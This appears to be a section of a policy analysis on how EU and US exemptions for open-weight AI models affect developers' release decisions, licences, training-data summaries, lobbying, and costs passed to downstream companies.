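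Some developers fear distillation and restrict it in their licences. Meta's Llama 2 licence forbade using the model's outputs "to improve any other AI model". Meta narrowed that ban in Llama 3.1, a year before the Commission's guidelines. Tencent still has a similar ban in its Hunyuan licence. A licence with such a clause probably fails the EU test too, because the clause restricts how people may use the model.

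### Models withheld from Europe

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models in the EU, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Its complaint was mainly about data protection law and whether it could train on European users' posts. An exemption from writing technical documentation could not have solved that problem.

The Llama 4 exclusion does not apply to people who use a product containing the model, so a European could use an American company's Llama 4 app, but a European company could not build one with the multimodal version. Meta has since brought other multimodal models to Europe itself. According to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), it put the image model Muse Image on the EU market on 7 July 2026.

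Tencent's exclusion for Hunyuan also covers the UK and South Korea, where the AI Act doesn't apply, so that law alone can't explain it. Tencent has also published the EU's required training-data summary for another model, Hy3, which suggests that the company isn't avoiding Europe altogether.

Both companies may have gained more from excluding the EU than they could have from the exemption. A developer that clearly excludes the EU avoids even the copyright policy and data summary that exempt developers must still provide. But it loses European companies as direct users, which is a lot to give up to avoid paperwork.

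### Studies of models that their developers call open

The best-known study of open-washing is *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), by Liesenfeld and Dingemanse of Radboud University. They judged more than 45 text and image generators as open, partly open or closed on each of 14 features, including the training data, code, scientific documentation, licence and means of access. Many of the systems that developers called open source were open-weight at best, and information about training and fine-tuning data was often missing.

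They warned that the AI Act would give developers a legal motive to describe models as open. The developers they studied were already doing this a year before the exemption applied, so reputation and free help from outside developers were evidently sufficient motives.

The European Open Source AI Index continues this work. Its entry for Llama 4 records that Meta described the pre-training data only as a mix of public data, licensed data and material from its own products, including Instagram and Facebook posts. The index found only an assurance about the quality of the fine-tuning data. *MusGO* (2025) applies a similar graded approach to music-generation models and treats openness as the sum of how open each component is.

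These scores help researchers and customers, but they don't show whether a developer qualifies for the exemption. Meta could publish all of Llama 4's training data, score much higher on a graded index and still fail the EU test because of the user limit in its licence. A developer that only wanted the exemption would change the licence and keep the data closed. Gemma 4's new licence fits that strategy, but it could equally be a result of ordinary competition.

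### Meta's choices

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, saying it was too restrictive and set Europe "down the wrong path". More than 25 companies signed, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Mistral, according to TechInformed. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese company was on the early list of signatories.

Refusing to sign the code did not remove any of Meta's duties or stop it from releasing models in the EU. It has published training-data summaries for Muse Spark, Muse Image and Muse Glimmer. Because the code is voluntary for both open and closed developers, the refusal is stronger evidence about Meta's view of EU regulation than about the exemption for open models.

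Meta's most important change came in April 2026, when it released the first Muse Spark as a closed model after years of publishing Llama's weights. The EU exemption had applied for eight months by then, but it doesn't cover models with systemic risk, as Constantin (2026) observes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. European law therefore offered Meta almost nothing for opening its best model, so the decision is limited evidence of whether the exemption keeps models open.

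The American exemption offered a better chance to see an effect. Officials presented it in August 2026, and Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in October. The timing is consistent with the exemption having encouraged the release, but the details fit that explanation poorly.

Meta had made version 1.2 available before it published the weights. Skipping a pre-release review has little benefit when the model is already available, and Meta might not have had to submit its models anyway. When Meta released the stronger version 1.3 in early September, it had not decided whether to publish the weights, although the same exemption would presumably have applied.

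By then, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was describing version 1.3 as ahead of any current Chinese model and competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5.1. A company can charge for a model that is better than the free alternatives, but version 1.2 was no longer Meta's best, so Meta gave up less by publishing it. The next month, Meta chose to keep a more advanced system called Muse Wonder proprietary, and Wang cited security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

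Before publishing the weights of version 1.2, Meta evaluated the model under its own safety framework, found that it met the thresholds for release, and gave it extra safety training because the weights would be public. The American exemption therefore did not lead Meta to skip testing altogether, but it left Meta to set the tests and judge the results. California's SB 53 may have required Meta to have a safety framework anyway.

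### Open releases by Mistral and Amazon

Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, in late October 2026, The Next Web reported. If Large 4 is above the EU ceiling, as its size suggests, Mistral has the same duties as it would for a closed model. Mistral had already signed the Code of Practice. Its business explains the release more easily than the exemption does, because European governments and companies that want to run a model on their own machines are likely customers for a French developer with downloadable weights.

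Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December. It pitched the model as an American alternative to Chinese ones, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Ergo was probably too far behind the leaders to count as state of the art under the American framework, so Amazon would not have faced a review even if it had kept the model closed. Amazon also earns money by renting out the computers on which customers run open models.

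Both releases can be explained without the exemption. Chinese developers had already shown that cheap, downloadable models attract users. Shepard (2026) adds in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider use of open models could increase chip sales for companies such as Nvidia, which also publishes its own models.

The Manhattan Institute attributes the leading laboratories' reluctance to publish partly to fear of distillation. Waiving a documentation duty does not reduce that fear, and publishing more detail about how a model works might increase it.

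| Release | What an exemption could have saved the developer | Likely rival causes |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open | In the EU, nothing if it is above the ceiling, and probably nothing below it because of the licence; in the US, little, since the model was already available | Chinese competition; Meta had stronger closed models to sell |
| Mistral Large 4 | Probably nothing in the EU | Demand for models that customers can run themselves |
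| Ergo | Probably nothing in the US review; possibly some EU paperwork, depending on its compute and licence | Price competition with Chinese models; sales of cloud computing |

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss under Apache 2.0 on 5 August 2025, three days after the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began. If it had published them four days earlier, it would have had until August 2027 to comply. The timing is some evidence that OpenAI did not plan the release around the Act.

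### How open developers have met their EU duties

Even exempt developers must publish summaries of their training data, and these summaries are the easiest way for outsiders to see how open developers treat their remaining duties. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab search for the summaries and grade each one from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the grading method.

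The Commission published its template for the summaries of training data on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish them began, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. By early 2026 only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab*.

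The large companies followed as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries and another 20 it considered missing as of 7 August 2026. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 missing ones. The number of published summaries it had found had doubled, but the share of required summaries it could find had slipped from 66% to 63% because the lab had also identified more models that needed one.

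Better searching may explain some of the increase. The researchers complain that companies put the summaries in obscure places, such as a general help page about the AI Act. But the rush around August 2026 suggests that developers respond to a duty once someone can enforce it. Before then, an exemption would have made little difference to them because nobody enforced the duty.

The grades vary more with the kind of developer than with openness. The best grades went mostly to European groups that publish their models, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, whose Apertus model received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for both. Microsoft's Phi-4, another open-weight model, got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. OpenAI's closed models mostly received a C+ and a D+.

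The researchers found no summary for OpenAI's gpt-oss or for any of four Granite models from IBM, which did very well in Stanford's transparency index. They also found none for many closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and several versions of Gemini.

The summaries are often vague. In August the researchers noted that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. A newspaper would learn little from such a summary about whether a developer had trained on its articles.

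Microsoft went beyond what the Commission's guidelines require by publishing a summary for Phi-2, a 2023 model with 2.7 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Training it took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, too little for the Commission to count it as a general-purpose model under its usual test. Since Microsoft completed the form anyway, it probably doesn't find doing so expensive. The full technical documentation would cost more, but Microsoft's behaviour fits the view that paperwork rarely determines what a large developer releases.

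Chinese developers have begun to comply, though unevenly. In August the researchers could find a summary from only one, MiniMax. By December they had also found summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.AI did not appear in any of the lab's lists. They may still have published summaries, because the lab's list of missing summaries is preliminary.

Between those dates, the Commission used its new powers for the first time. The AI Office sent formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency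 measures* (2026). The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright.

The Commission did not name the companies, so it is unclear whether Moonshot was among them. The requests may have prompted DeepSeek and Tencent to publish, but the timing alone doesn't show that.

Compliance with the other duties above the ceiling is harder to observe, because developers send their risk assessments and incident reports to the AI Office. Most of the public information comes from voluntary work, such as Z.AI's risk framework and its staged release of GLM-5.3, or from the British and American tests of Kimi K3. Those tests took place before Moonshot published the weights, but they don't show that Moonshot met its European duties.

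### Lobbying for the exemption

Exemptions may change what developers release, but companies that publish or profit from open models also influence the exemptions by lobbying for them.

In his essay for Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy attributes the American exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. They were responding to proposals for export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. MacCarthy thinks the campaign "overshot its mark", because companies set out to prevent a ban, which he also opposes, but open models ended up exempt from the safety review as well.

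Officials in the Trump administration repeatedly tried to impose those restrictions, according to an Axios account summarised by PPC Land. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required a licence for American access to them. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about innovation stopped each attempt.

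One source for that account said that every few months, leading laboratories or their allies brought officials a proposal to ban open-source models. Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban on open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google signed the July letter defending them. The proposals gave defenders of open models a reason to organise, whoever made them.

If companies obtained the exemption because they already planned to publish, a later rise in open releases would overstate the exemption's effect. The lobbying may have mattered more for preventing restrictions than for winning relief from the review, because a developer deciding whether to build a business on open weights probably worries more about a ban next year than about a 30-day test.

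A less prominent dispute concerns the word "open". In a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, participants called on the open-source community to denounce Meta's use of the term, and one suggested sending a letter to enforce the organisation's trademark. Until 2025, the dispute was mainly about reputation. In the EU, the definition now also determines who must write technical documentation, so the AI Office may have to consider disputes about licence clauses.

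### Work passed on to other companies

Under the exemption, the developer does not have to prepare information for downstream providers, but some of them still need it. A company that wants to know how the model performed in safety tests, or what kinds of data it was trained on, may have to ask the developer, run its own tests or hire someone to run them.

In an invented example, the exemption saves a developer $150,000, but 300 companies each spend $2,000 reconstructing information that the developer could have given them. Together they spend $600,000, four times the saving. If only 50 companies need the information, they spend $100,000 and the exemption still saves money overall. The exemption is therefore most likely to waste effort when a model is popular.

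Nemko Digital advises companies that build on other developers' models to check what documentation, security information and evidence of risk management their suppliers provide. An exempt model may come from a download page, with no supplier in the usual sense. In *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI*, Hodge (2026) reports that regulators worry companies may be unknowingly taking on significant risk, because supposedly open-source software can depend heavily on Chinese AI.

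Licences create more work of the same kind. A company that wants to host Kimi K3 has to add its affiliates' revenue to its own, and a European company that wants to use Llama 4 has to find out whether the version it would use is multimodal. Neither company can rely on a press release that calls the model "open". Databases such as ScanCode LicenseDB collect the licence texts, but somebody still has to read them and decide whether they allow what the company plans to do.

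The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, according to Mätzler. Both are more useful against closed developers that withhold required information than against exempt developers, which don't have to provide it. That difference will matter more from December 2027, when the EU's main duties for listed high-risk uses begin. A company that sells a recruitment tool built on an exempt model will then have to document the tool for regulators, including behaviour that only the model's developer may be able to explain.
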